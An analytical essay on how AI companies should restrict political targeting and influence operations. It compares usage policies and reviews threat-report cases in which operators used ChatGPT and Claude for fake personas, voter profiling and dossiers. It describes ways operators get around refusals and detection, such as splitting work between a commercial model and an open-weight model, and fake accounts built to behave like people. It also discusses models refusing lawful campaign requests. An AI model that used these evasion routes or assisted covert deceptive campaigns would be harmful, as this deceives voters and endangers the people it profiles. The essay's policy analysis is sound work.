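The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses broader language. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

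Targeting therefore counts even if no one is deceived. The definition also covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, so it would include an operation aimed at forty officials. Under the code, developers should also consider how much a model helps someone else with targeting, a factor missing from OpenAI's former persuasion category and Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold.

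However, assessing a risk does not mean refusing a task. Under the text reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. A developer could assess voter targeting carefully, decide the risk was tolerable and permit it. Meta declined to sign the code, which the European Partnership for Democracy cites as a reason to prefer binding law.

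### The honest campaigner

The main objection to function-based rules is that they also restrict honest users. The European Union acknowledges in its own regulation that targeting can help reach and inform citizens. A first-time council candidate with three volunteers might benefit a lot from a model that could work out which households care about the bus route. The incumbent's party may already employ someone to do this. A ban could therefore deprive challengers of a cheap substitute for such staff without affecting well-funded campaigns or influence operators who use open-weight models.

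Defenders can reply by limiting the rule to political targeting of individuals. Anthropic's 2025 clause was roughly like this, and the EU regulation similarly restricts only targeting that uses personal data. Under such a rule, a blood donation service could still choose a message for each donor, and a researcher could still map who reposts whom. The council candidate could ask what worries renters in general, but couldn't upload the electoral roll and get a message for each voter. The candidate would lose something, but fairly little, because they could still send everyone the same leaflet or knock on doors. OpenAI's rule is harder to defend this way because it also covers whole audiences.

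A company could soften the rule further by copying the EU's consent requirement and letting campaigns target people who had agreed to be targeted. But the company usually couldn't verify that consent, and a dishonest operator would lie about it.

Narrowing the rule to individual voters protects most honest users but gives up much of the original argument. The claim about trained staff was strongest for planning, and the swarm argument relied heavily on mapping communities. The narrower rule restricts neither planning nor mapping. It would still stop a campaign from using the model to send a true but discouraging message to selected people, without the company having to prove intent. The benefit depends largely on how much more persuasive a message becomes when a model picks its recipient.

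Like OpenAI's ban, the narrower rule would miss many influence operations. A covert campaign against sanctions might target a few dozen journalists and legislators rather than voters. Defenders could extend the rule to cover decision-makers, as the code of practice does in its definition of manipulation. But charities, trade unions and businesses regularly work out which legislator to approach and with which argument, so the extended rule would again restrict honest users, and more of them.

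## The case for banning deception and leaving analysis open

Defenders of a deception-based rule think an influence operation is wrong because it hides its sponsor or fakes its support. Everyone in politics works out whom to talk to and what those people care about, so leaving this analysis open avoids restricting charities and trade unions.

Suppose a water company wants to build a reservoir. It maps the valley's clubs and committees, notices that the secretary of the angling club also sits on the parish council, and writes to her on its own letterhead. This is lobbying, and she can discount the letter because she knows who sent it. Suppose instead that the company uses the same map but writes to her as Friends of the Valley, a residents' group that doesn't exist. She may well conclude that her neighbours want a reservoir. The company used the map for both letters, so the map can't be what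 makes the second one wrong. If the company had no map and posted as Friends of the Valley on every local forum, it would still be deceiving people.

The analysis still contributed to the harm, because the map helped the fake letter reach the right person. A van also helps a burglar, but the law bans burglary and lets people own vans. That works as long as the police catch some burglars, and a rule against deception similarly depends on somebody noticing the deception.

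Defenders also have to accept some open campaigning that looks bad, such as the signed message about three-hour queues that goes only to an opponent's supporters. Anthropic's ban on suppressing turnout wouldn't apply because it covers only deception and intimidation. Defenders can reply that a signature lets the opponent complain, but the opponent has to see the message first, which is less likely when the campaign chooses who receives it.

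### Platform rules against fake accounts

Social media companies adopted this approach well before AI companies did. Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in a video what the company meant by "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and how it differed from "fake news". When Facebook removed two Russian networks the following month, Gleicher (2019) wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia* that the company was acting on the accounts' behaviour, "not the content they post".

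Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) uses "coordinated inauthentic behavior" only for campaigns that rely mainly on fake accounts. It describes 17 networks that the company removed that month. One network in Brazil used 34 Facebook accounts and 18 Instagram accounts to promote mayoral candidates in three municipalities, and Facebook linked it to a public relations firm. Such firms routinely promote candidates and must decide which towns to concentrate on. Facebook objected to the accounts that misled people about who was behind them.

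Facebook applied the same rule no matter who ran the network. That month, it linked other networks to people associated with the French military and to people associated with a Ukrainian anti-corruption group. This consistency is an advantage for a company that doesn't want to judge political causes.

The best-known theoretical version of this case comes from François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, written while she was at Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. She distinguishes manipulative actors, who knowingly run covert campaigns; deceptive behaviour, the techniques they use; and harmful content. She argues that deceptive behaviour is meant to make a few people appear to have the impact of many. She found that American public debate focused mostly on actors and governments focused mostly on content, while technology companies had converged on behaviour.

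A hoax from 2014 shows how content, behaviour and actor differ. Apparently unconnected Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical leak in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as false. The accounts' behaviour was also deceptive, because they coordinated to look like a spontaneous local panic. Platforms and the American government took several years to confirm that the actor was the Russian Internet Research Agency. A company with a rule about behaviour could have removed the accounts without waiting for that confirmation, even if the story had been true.

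However, François concludes that actors, behaviour and content all matter, and that policies built around one type of remedy are insufficient. Her framework also has no obvious place for the choice of audience, which is neither an actor nor content, and isn't deceptive in itself. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes a fourth category, distribution, where audience targeting arguably fits better. Supporters of a deception-based rule can therefore cite François for separating behaviour from actors and content, but not for the claim that only behaviour matters.

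There is also a legal precedent in California's bot law, which François quotes. It prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is exempt. The law doesn't restrict how the bot's owner chooses whom to contact.

Deception can be hard to define, though. ISD's *Hoodwinked* (2020) called Facebook's policy "still somewhat cloaked in mystery", two years after the company began publishing its removals. François also found enforcement opaque across the industry. She wanted platforms to explain how they would notify users who had broken the rules in good faith and whether those users could appeal. Facebook admitted that deceptive campaigns blur the line between healthy debate and manipulation.

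Anonymity is especially hard to handle under a ban on deception. François warns that banning anonymity would silence vulnerable people while doing little to stop well-funded operators. Anthropic forbids intentionally concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, and lists no exception for people in danger. A dissident group that hid its donors from a hostile government would break the rule as written. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to ban such a group, but its staff would have to distinguish protecting a donor from misleading an audience.

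### Why Anthropic dropped its targeting ban

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its original blanket ban on political uses had seemed appropriate "given the unknown risks of AI-generated content" to democratic processes.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced the end of the narrower ban on targeting and gave two examples of legitimate work its rules had blocked: nonprofits preparing voter information in several languages, and officials telling voters about ballots that needed correction.

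Voter assistance and campaign targeting can both involve using personal data to decide who gets which message. In many American states, if a postal ballot arrives without a signature, officials contact the voter, who has a few days to fix it. An official might use Claude to sort a list of these voters by what was wrong with each ballot, then send each group different instructions. A nonprofit might use voters' records to work out who needs a leaflet in Vietnamese. Neither is trying to win votes, but their tasks are hard to distinguish from campaign targeting by structure alone.

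The examples are better evidence for an exemption than for dropping the whole ban. Anthropic could have fixed both problems by permitting neutral information about voting, while still protecting against personalised persuasion by refusing to match voters to a candidate's messages.

It is hard to decide what is neutral. Parties also contact voters about faulty ballots, and they prefer to contact their own supporters. A registration charity might pick neighbourhoods where it expects most new voters to favour one side. To apply the exemption, Anthropic would have to judge why the user chose those people, and the main attraction of a function-based rule was that it avoided such judgments. This is a decent argument for the change, though a company could still exempt election offices and accept some disputes about everyone else.

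Rijo describes the result as a policy that "says more about deception and less about specific business models". Anthropic also now states that its policy doesn't categorically prohibit any industry or line of business. A political consultancy can therefore use Claude to segment an electorate but not to invent a residents' group.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, were about elections or voting, and about 0.002% included requests that broke its election rules. That is roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections.

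If those percentages apply to the whole sample, there were about 1,275 election conversations and five violations. A filter that caught all five violations but wrongly blocked 1% of the other election conversations would block about 13 innocent ones. Any filter has this problem, including one for deception, but a function-based rule also blocks honest people even when it is enforced without error, because it forbids the task they want to do.

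The same figures weaken Anthropic's case a little. The targeting ban was still in force that week, so requests for forbidden targeting should have counted as violations. Either very few people on Claude.ai were making such requests, or Anthropic didn't recognise them. If few people were making them, the ban didn't hinder ordinary users much. It may have been a bigger obstacle for developers who build campaign software on Claude, but figures for the consumer app are weak evidence about them.

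### Who else needs the analysis

Candidates are the most obvious users, and Anthropic treats much campaign work as legitimate in its testing. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test that pairs 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude should help with the legitimate requests, so refusing them counts against it.

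In public health, the choice of messenger can matter as much as the message. The methods in the organ donation study on Weibo and the Dutch study of school classes would also suit an influence operation. A rule against ranking people by influence would either block this work or need an exception for health, which someone running an influence operation could exploit by claiming to promote vaccination.

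Marketing is the largest everyday use of audience analysis, and probably the hardest to separate from politics. A shop that divides its customers into new parents and pensioners is doing what a campaign does with voters. Marketing work is sometimes deceptive, and Facebook's December 2020 report links several networks of fake accounts to marketing or public relations firms. But fake accounts are a much better sign of deception than customer segments are.

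Small advocacy groups need to know which officials make a decision and who can reach them. A group that wants a ramp at a railway station might list the councillors on the transport committee, find out which of them have spoken about disability, and look for a local charity that already knows them. This is influencer ranking with some network mapping, and it is how people without money usually get anything from a government.

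Journalists and researchers use the same methods to expose influence operations. They often start with one suspicious account and look for others that share its links, posting times or followers. According to Facebook, at least 10 of the 17 networks it removed in December 2020 were discovered through work with outside partners or open-source reporting. For example, the German outlets WELT and netzpolitik.org had reported on part of a network from the Luhansk region of Ukraine, and Graphika's researchers shared information about a Russian network active in the Central African Republic.

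Function-based rules have already hindered such research. François notes that some platforms' terms prevented outsiders from collecting the data they needed to find deceptive behaviour, or directly prohibited using data to detect it. Some of these restrictions had good reasons, such as protecting users' privacy, but they left platforms with far more information about covert campaigns than anyone who might check their work. A general ban on network mapping by AI companies would make this worse, because an investigator's request looks much like an operator's.

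### Who loses most from a ban

A refusal hurts users more when they have fewer alternatives. A national party can have its data team match voters to messages, or hire a consultancy, while a tenants' group may have one member who can work on a spreadsheet in their spare time. If Claude and ChatGPT both refuse, the party loses some convenience, but the tenants probably send everybody the same leaflet. The gap is wider when a group needs to reach people in several languages, because a small nonprofit often can't pay translators or find out where it needs them.

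Voters may also have the least information in contests with little money. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people mostly asked Claude for facts, such as how to register or where candidates stood. In lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote, plausibly because they had heard very little from the campaigns. If so, tools that help a poorly funded campaign find the voters who care about its issue could be quite useful, although the figures describe voters' questions, not campaigns' needs.

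Rich campaigns can use the models too, and they have better data to put into them, which weakens this argument. A party with twenty years of canvassing records may gain more from automated targeting than a newcomer with only an electoral roll. If so, a ban that both obeyed would help the newcomer. But a party with its own analysts could do the targeting without the models, so the ban would probably still hurt the newcomer on balance.

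The other problem is that covert operators can also be small. At least 12 of the 17 networks in Facebook's December 2020 report targeted people in their own countries, and most had little or no following. A local firm that uses 52 fake accounts to promote a mayor may be as short of analysts as the tenants' group. Refusals hurt anyone who lacks an alternative, honest or not. The distributional argument is therefore strong against a ban that mainly catches honest users, but it doesn't show how many dishonest users the ban would also catch.

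### When the deception comes later

The hardest case for a deception-based rule is a request that contains no deception. Suppose a user uploads public data on who reposts whom in a debate about farm subsidies, and asks for the forty accounts that best connect farmers with environmentalists. Claude calculates betweenness centrality and returns a list. The next day, the user has an open-weight model write messages from thirty invented farmers, and sends them to those forty accounts.

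The user has broken Anthropic's policy, since the list contributed to a deceptive campaign. But Anthropic could not have known this from the conversation, because a researcher studying polarisation could have uploaded the same file and asked the same question. The policy is right to forbid this use, but Anthropic has no way to enforce it in this case.

A function-based rule does better only if it covers the task. OpenAI's ban on matching voters to campaign messages wouldn't cover it, because the user hasn't mentioned an election or a message. OpenAI's rule against classifying people by their social behaviour would cover it on a literal reading, but it would also cover the organ donation researchers. Without evidence of deception, a provider can refuse this operator only by refusing everyone who asks for the same calculation.

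Defenders of the deception-based rule usually reply that a company can see more than one request. The same person might ask for the list on Monday, thirty farmers' biographies on Tuesday and a posting schedule on Wednesday. The list looks innocent by itself but suspicious beside the biographies. Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse, and the company tests models with simulated conversations that follow an operator's tactics step by step.

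Those tests suggest that this is harder than judging single requests. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 of the paired election requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In the longer simulated influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. The tests differed in more than length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of spreading a campaign over several steps. The figures also exclude the effect of any additional account monitoring.

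Automation could make the deception easier for AI companies to detect. If an operator uses one agent to plan the campaign, choose the audience and run the fake accounts, the whole operation passes through one company's systems. Anthropic tested whether its models could run such campaigns without human prompting. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. But an operator who expects a refusal has reason to split the work, using Claude to choose the audience and an open-weight model to run the fake accounts.

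The reply therefore works only if operators do enough of the deceptive work with the same company, and the company can connect it to the analysis. That connection would be harder to make if operators used several accounts, or a reseller that mixes many customers' requests. It would also be harder if the operator were a marketing agency with sixty clients, one of them covert, because most of the agency's work would be genuine.

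It also assumes that extra context makes honest users look honest. It often will, since the organ donation researcher's other conversations are probably about organ donation. But a journalist investigating the thirty farmers might paste in their posts, compare their biographies and map everyone they contacted, which could look a lot like running them. Anthropic can now act on suspicion, so it would need to look closely enough to tell the journalist from the operator. It would also need to do this before the operator downloads the forty names, because closing the account afterwards wouldn't take them back.

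## The case for acting on accounts and platforms instead of models

The operator who asked Claude for forty well-connected accounts in the farm subsidy debate could have got much the same list from free software. Some critics conclude that AI companies shouldn't try to control analysis through the model. They argue that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, that an operator who is refused can go elsewhere, and that the later fake accounts and paid posts are easier to act on.

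This position is compatible with a usage policy that bans deceptive campaigns. An AI company could still investigate an operator and close their account, and a social media company could still remove the thirty invented farmers. The critics object to training a model to refuse the calculation.

### What the model can't see

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes the general argument. Its main example is phishing, in which an email tricks somebody into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

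Disinformation has the same problem, because an operator can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The argument arguably applies even more strongly to analytic help, as the farm subsidy request showed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mostly sit where attackers use a model's output. These defences include email scanners and lists of bad links for phishing, and finding and labelling bot accounts on social media for influence operations.

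Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions, though. An image model can't determine whether the person in a nude image has consented, but they still think a blanket refusal is worthwhile, because users lose much less when a model refuses all nudes than when it refuses all emails. A defender of OpenAI's ban on matching voters to messages could make a similar argument. The model can't distinguish an honest campaign from a dishonest one, but the company might decide that so few people need the task that a ban is justified. A ban on all network mapping would be closer to a ban on emails. The argument from missing context is therefore strong against broad function-based rules and weaker against narrow ones. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

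Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a company can monitor a closed model and identify misuse afterwards, which they consider far easier than making the model safe. By then, an investigator may have the finished campaign as evidence of what the user wanted. This supports closing accounts, but it depends on the AI company continuing to monitor how people use its model.

### Reaching people

The case for relying on platforms also depends on what operators find difficult. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that the bottleneck is reaching people with misinformation, not creating it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that a personalised message can reach a voter either through a conversation with a chatbot or through an existing platform. On a platform, the operator still has to buy ads or build an audience, and the platform can intervene.

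This argument applies mainly to content and is weaker for analysis. If reaching people is the hard part, a good list of accounts that could reach them may help an operator more than another thousand posts. Simon and Altay doubt that AI makes targeting much more effective, partly because campaigns often have incomplete data about voters and strategists overrule their models. Their doubts are about how much targeting achieves, which leaves open who should restrict it.

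Social media companies also can't remove what never appears on their platforms. An operator who emails forty legislators under false names might never need a fake Facebook account. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge more generally that defending against misuse after the model has produced its output burdens the rest of society while the developer keeps the profits.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

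OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes an operation that went ahead after a model refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia.

The user supplied a plan with six elements:

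- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
- criticise her position on immigration, including through emails to politicians from invented foreign residents
- use fake accounts and recruited local users to complain about the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs
- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on it. At the end of October, the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics, leaving out Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support and had launched several hashtags, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside memes that did not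 appear to come from its models.

The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but OpenAI does not say what tool, if any, replaced ChatGPT for the planning. The user had already written most of the plan, so the team may simply have carried it out. In other reports, the user described 300 operators in one province and said that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, though OpenAI could not confirm this claim about the models. The user also described using AI for monitoring, profiling and writing. The case is good evidence that a well-staffed operator can manage without one company's help, but much weaker evidence that it found an equally good model.

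Removing accounts may have done more damage to the operation. By the user's own count, platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. The posts OpenAI could find had very little engagement, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI thinks its evidence was probably incomplete, and the posts platforms had already removed may have done better.

The operators' first hashtag was awkward Japanese, and in November accounts posting the same memes used a more idiomatic version. ChatGPT might have corrected the phrase before the launch if it hadn't refused to help, although a decent open-weight model might have corrected it too.

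The case doesn't test a function-based rule, because the plan included fake accounts and invented residents, which a ban on deception already covered. If the user had only asked which Japanese influencers often discuss immigration, ChatGPT would have had much less reason to refuse.

### GoLaxy

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe it as a seller of this kind of analysis. The Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson released the 399 pages of material in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to a New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy denied creating a bot network or doing any work related to elections, and called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". Some of the documents are sales material, which is better evidence of what GoLaxy told customers it could do than of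 what it did.

The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation. In the documents, GoLaxy claimed that around the time of Hong Kong's national security legislation, it filtered 180,000 Twitter users there down to about 3,000 key actors and more than 100 opinion leaders, which is a form of influencer ranking.

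GoLaxy also had a database that linked Taiwan's political parties to their founders and leaders and recorded each party's attitude toward China. Customers could look up which politicians led anti-China campaigns in a particular place. Another project aimed to collect at least 50,000 news articles and classify the people in them as hardline, friendly, swing or objective. The company had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025).

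DeepSeek is the language model most clearly connected with GoLaxy. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that GoLaxy used it to bring invented online personas to life. Ohlberg (2026) writes in *Outsourcing Influence* that GoLaxy also claims DeepSeek's products improved its monitoring of public opinion, which is analytic help. GoLaxy had a commercial reason to make this claim, and Ohlberg does not report a test of it.

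Much of GoLaxy's analysis probably predates DeepSeek's best-known models. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before DeepSeek released R1. If the Hong Kong ranking was for the 2020 security law, as seems likely, GoLaxy did it about two years before ChatGPT existed, so a refusal by an American company could not have prevented it.

Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy struggled to create fake accounts on platforms such as Facebook and was short of money. Because platforms were good at detecting coordinated accounts, GoLaxy moved from bulk automation to accounts that behaved more like people. Each posted from a single device with a stable internet address and kept to one time zone. These accounts were harder to detect, but each took more work.

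Researchers disagree about how worried to be. Goldstein and Benson wrote in a Salt Lake Tribune opinion article (2025) that the days of low-tech operations with limited impact "are over". Ohlberg thinks the new systems are still flawed and mostly depend on human operators. Doublethink Lab attributed only four social media accounts to GoLaxy with confidence, which could mean the operation was small or the accounts were convincing.

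### Commercial software and open-weight models

GoLaxy is one of many Chinese companies that monitor public opinion. Ohlberg traces much of the demand to a 2016 government directive that required public bodies to respond promptly when criticism spread online. Courts, hospitals and universities now buy software that tracks discussions in real time and alerts them when criticism is growing. Some products also give paid commenters tasks and talking points and coordinate when and where they post. One vendor, TRS, specialises in predicting election results. Most of these tools were designed for use in China, and Ohlberg suspects this limits how well they work abroad.

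Operators elsewhere have substitutes too. Marketing companies sell tools that find and rank influencers, and the network analysis packages are free. But those packages can't identify, from 10,000 people's posts, who is wavering on sanctions. Benson (2026) writes in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that data that once needed "armies of human analysts" can now be used to profile individuals at scale.

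Open-weight models can do at least some of this reading. Simon and Altay cite experiments in which GPT-4 and similar models inferred people's location and occupation from public texts such as Reddit posts. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current open-weight models are considerably more capable. An operator could collect public posts and have a local model label each account's views and write the NetworkX code to rank the accounts, without any AI company seeing the work.

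If the model did the labelling badly, the operator could fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples. Developers do this routinely. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that 39% of the fine-tuned models created in the first half of 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family.

Suppose an analyst needs 40 hours to rank a set of accounts by hand, four hours with a local open-weight model and three with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT refuses, an operator who already has the local model loses one hour, while a charity worker who takes the refusal as final and does the job by hand loses 37. The figures are invented, but the substitution argument works only if refusals hinder honest users more than they hinder operators.

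The gap would be much smaller if the charity worker also switched to another model, and many open-weight models are available through ordinary chat websites. Critics therefore can't assume that only operators can switch easily. Operators are plausibly more willing to switch, since they are paid to persist and already intend to break rules. A charity might be reluctant to upload its members' details to an unfamiliar service, or might think the refusal meant it was doing something wrong.

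### Free-expression objections

Groups that defend free expression worry about how refusals affect lawful users. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models*, a report from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered all 24 requests for arguments but only 58% of the 40 requests for a Facebook post. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 100% and 68%. Both companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are out of date, but they show how a model can discuss a political position freely and still refuse to help somebody campaign for it.

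Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also compared the companies' written rules with international human rights standards. Under these standards, a restriction on expression should be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be the least intrusive measure that works. Seven of the eight companies had rules on disinformation, but none of them fully explained what harm would justify a restriction.

They do not discuss voter targeting or network mapping, but their test can apply to both. The right to free expression includes seeking information, such as a list of the councillors most likely to support a railway ramp. OpenAI's ban on matching voters to campaign messages does fairly well on clarity, at least compared with a ban on anything "misleading". It does worse on necessity, because OpenAI would have to explain why closing deceptive users' accounts wasn't enough. Anthropic's deception-based rule has a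 clearer aim, but users may find it harder to predict which analysis will look suspicious.

Refusals can also affect some political causes more than others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. In an example from AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising China's leader or the king of Thailand.

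The Board examined criticism of governments, not audience analysis. But if models are similarly cautious about analysis, they might refuse to help exiled activists find sympathetic journalists, while the police force pursuing those activists used a local model. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that some safeguards are necessary, but object to vague or disproportionate rules.

### What refusals might still achieve

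Defenders of refusals can accept that operators have substitutes and still think refusing is worthwhile. An operator who has to install a local model, fine-tune it and check its work has less time and money for the campaign. The Takaichi campaign appeared about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to plan it. Nobody outside the operation knows how much, if at all, the refusal delayed it, but even a few days could matter just before an election.

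Some operators also seem to want the leading American models despite having alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools with both Chinese and foreign models, including OpenAI's and Meta's. They may have chosen the foreign models for their quality, but familiarity or convenience could also explain the choice.

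Quality probably matters most for long, complicated work, such as the automated campaigns Anthropic tested. Any advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up, so a company would need to keep checking whether its refusals still made a difference.

The other part of the reply is that an AI company may see an operation before any platform does. This is a good reason to monitor accounts, but it doesn't necessarily favour refusals. An operator who keeps getting refused might move all their work to a local model, where OpenAI would learn nothing about it. The Takaichi user came back after being refused and gave OpenAI a detailed account of the campaign, but a more careful operator might not have. However, a company that keeps answering a suspected operator in order to watch them is helping with the campaign in the meantime.

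### What research could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers could measure. They could ask people with and without analytic training to find the forty accounts in a public dataset that best connect two communities. Some would use a leading model with its safeguards off, some an open-weight model, and others only ordinary software. By comparing the time and quality of the first two groups' work, researchers could estimate how much a refusal hinders an operator who switches to an open-weight model. Comparing the first and last groups would let them estimate the effect on an operator who gives up on AI. Planning a month-long campaign would need a separate test, because the gap between models may be larger for that task.

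AI companies have records of whether users rephrase a refused request, return later with other work or stop using the service. Social media platforms know how many fake accounts they remove before those accounts reach an audience. If most refused operators left and platforms caught their accounts early, the case for relying on platforms would be much stronger. If they left but platforms missed their accounts, AI companies would have to decide whether the refusals had delayed the campaigns enough to justify losing the ability to monitor the operators.

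Better figures wouldn't settle how many charities it is acceptable to refuse in order to delay one covert campaign by two weeks, or whether a private company should judge which political analysis is suspicious.

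## What operators have used AI models for

In the published cases, operators used AI models mainly to write. Many also asked for analysis, though usually something simple, such as a list of bloggers or the best time of day to post. A few operations in 2026 went much further, using Claude to profile voters, compile files on lawmakers or plan whole campaigns. Influencer ranking and network mapping hardly appear.

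Almost all the evidence of how operators have used AI models comes from AI companies' threat reports. The companies see only what passes through their models, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), for example, presents its cases as clear illustrations of emerging trends, so they are probably not typical. The published cases are good evidence of what some operators have tried, but counting them is a poor way to estimate what most operators do.

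### Anthropic's nine cases

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude. The operators included governments, state media, marketing firms and an exiled opposition movement, and their audiences were on six continents. The table sorts the help each operation got.

| Operation | Content help | Analytic help | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio operation, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, graphics, forged documents | Staffing decisions, tracking opposition politicians | Content |
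| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Articles in about 20 languages | None described | Content |
| Commercial election platform, Malaysia | Rewritten news, false dossiers | Voter profiles for every constituency | Both |
| Russian state media desks | Articles, captions, broadcast scripts | None described | Content |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Posts in six languages | Campaign plans, timing schemes, target databases | Both |
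| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, image prompts | None described | Content |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, articles, invented spokespeople | Profiles of people inside Iran | Both |
| Fake grassroots posts, Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | None described | Content |
| Operation directed from the United Arab Emirates | Human rights reports, United Nations testimony | Files on lawmakers, journalists and UN experts | Both |

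All nine operations got help with content. Five also got help with analysis, which was a major part of the work in four of them. The analysis was mostly sorting people into groups, researching individuals and drawing up plans. Anthropic doesn't clearly describe anyone using Claude to rank influencers or map a network in any of the nine.

Every one of these operations also deceived its audience, so a rule against deception would forbid them all. This supports such a rule less than it seems to, because Anthropic's investigators look for fake personas and fake news sites. An operator who used Claude only to study an audience would probably pass for a market researcher and never appear in the table.

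### Profiling voters, activists and lawmakers

The operation with the most elaborate audience targeting was in Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to what its documents called a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The operators fed census data, electoral data and millions of voter records into the platform. They used it to profile and target voters in each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on divisions over race, religion and royalty.

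The same platform controlled about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign. Customers could set the number of artificial views for a politician, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on the prime minister's account. The operators also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and wrote dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. They tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

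Claude's main analytic contribution was helping to build the targeting system. Anthropic doesn't say the model itself picked a message for each group of voters. If the finished software did the matching, the operator could have kept using it after losing access to Claude, but would have needed another model to rewrite the news.

The network aligned with the exiled opposition focused more on individuals. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK) and found that at least four of the people involved worked for official media of the group's political wing. The network collected material from more than 500 social media channels and used it to profile people inside Iran. It grouped these people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. It also used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles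 of dozens of individuals.

The operators also had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. At one point the impersonation accounts sent an invented breaking news headline to more than 30 people at once.

As this case shows, analysis can harm the people in the data as well as the audience. For somebody in Iran with an arrest record, a file listing their politics and home city could be dangerous even if no message ever persuaded them.

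The operation directed from the United Arab Emirates had the narrowest targets. A single user, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to Emirati officials, worked to discredit the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement the UAE opposes. The user compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The user also compiled files on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent human rights experts) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

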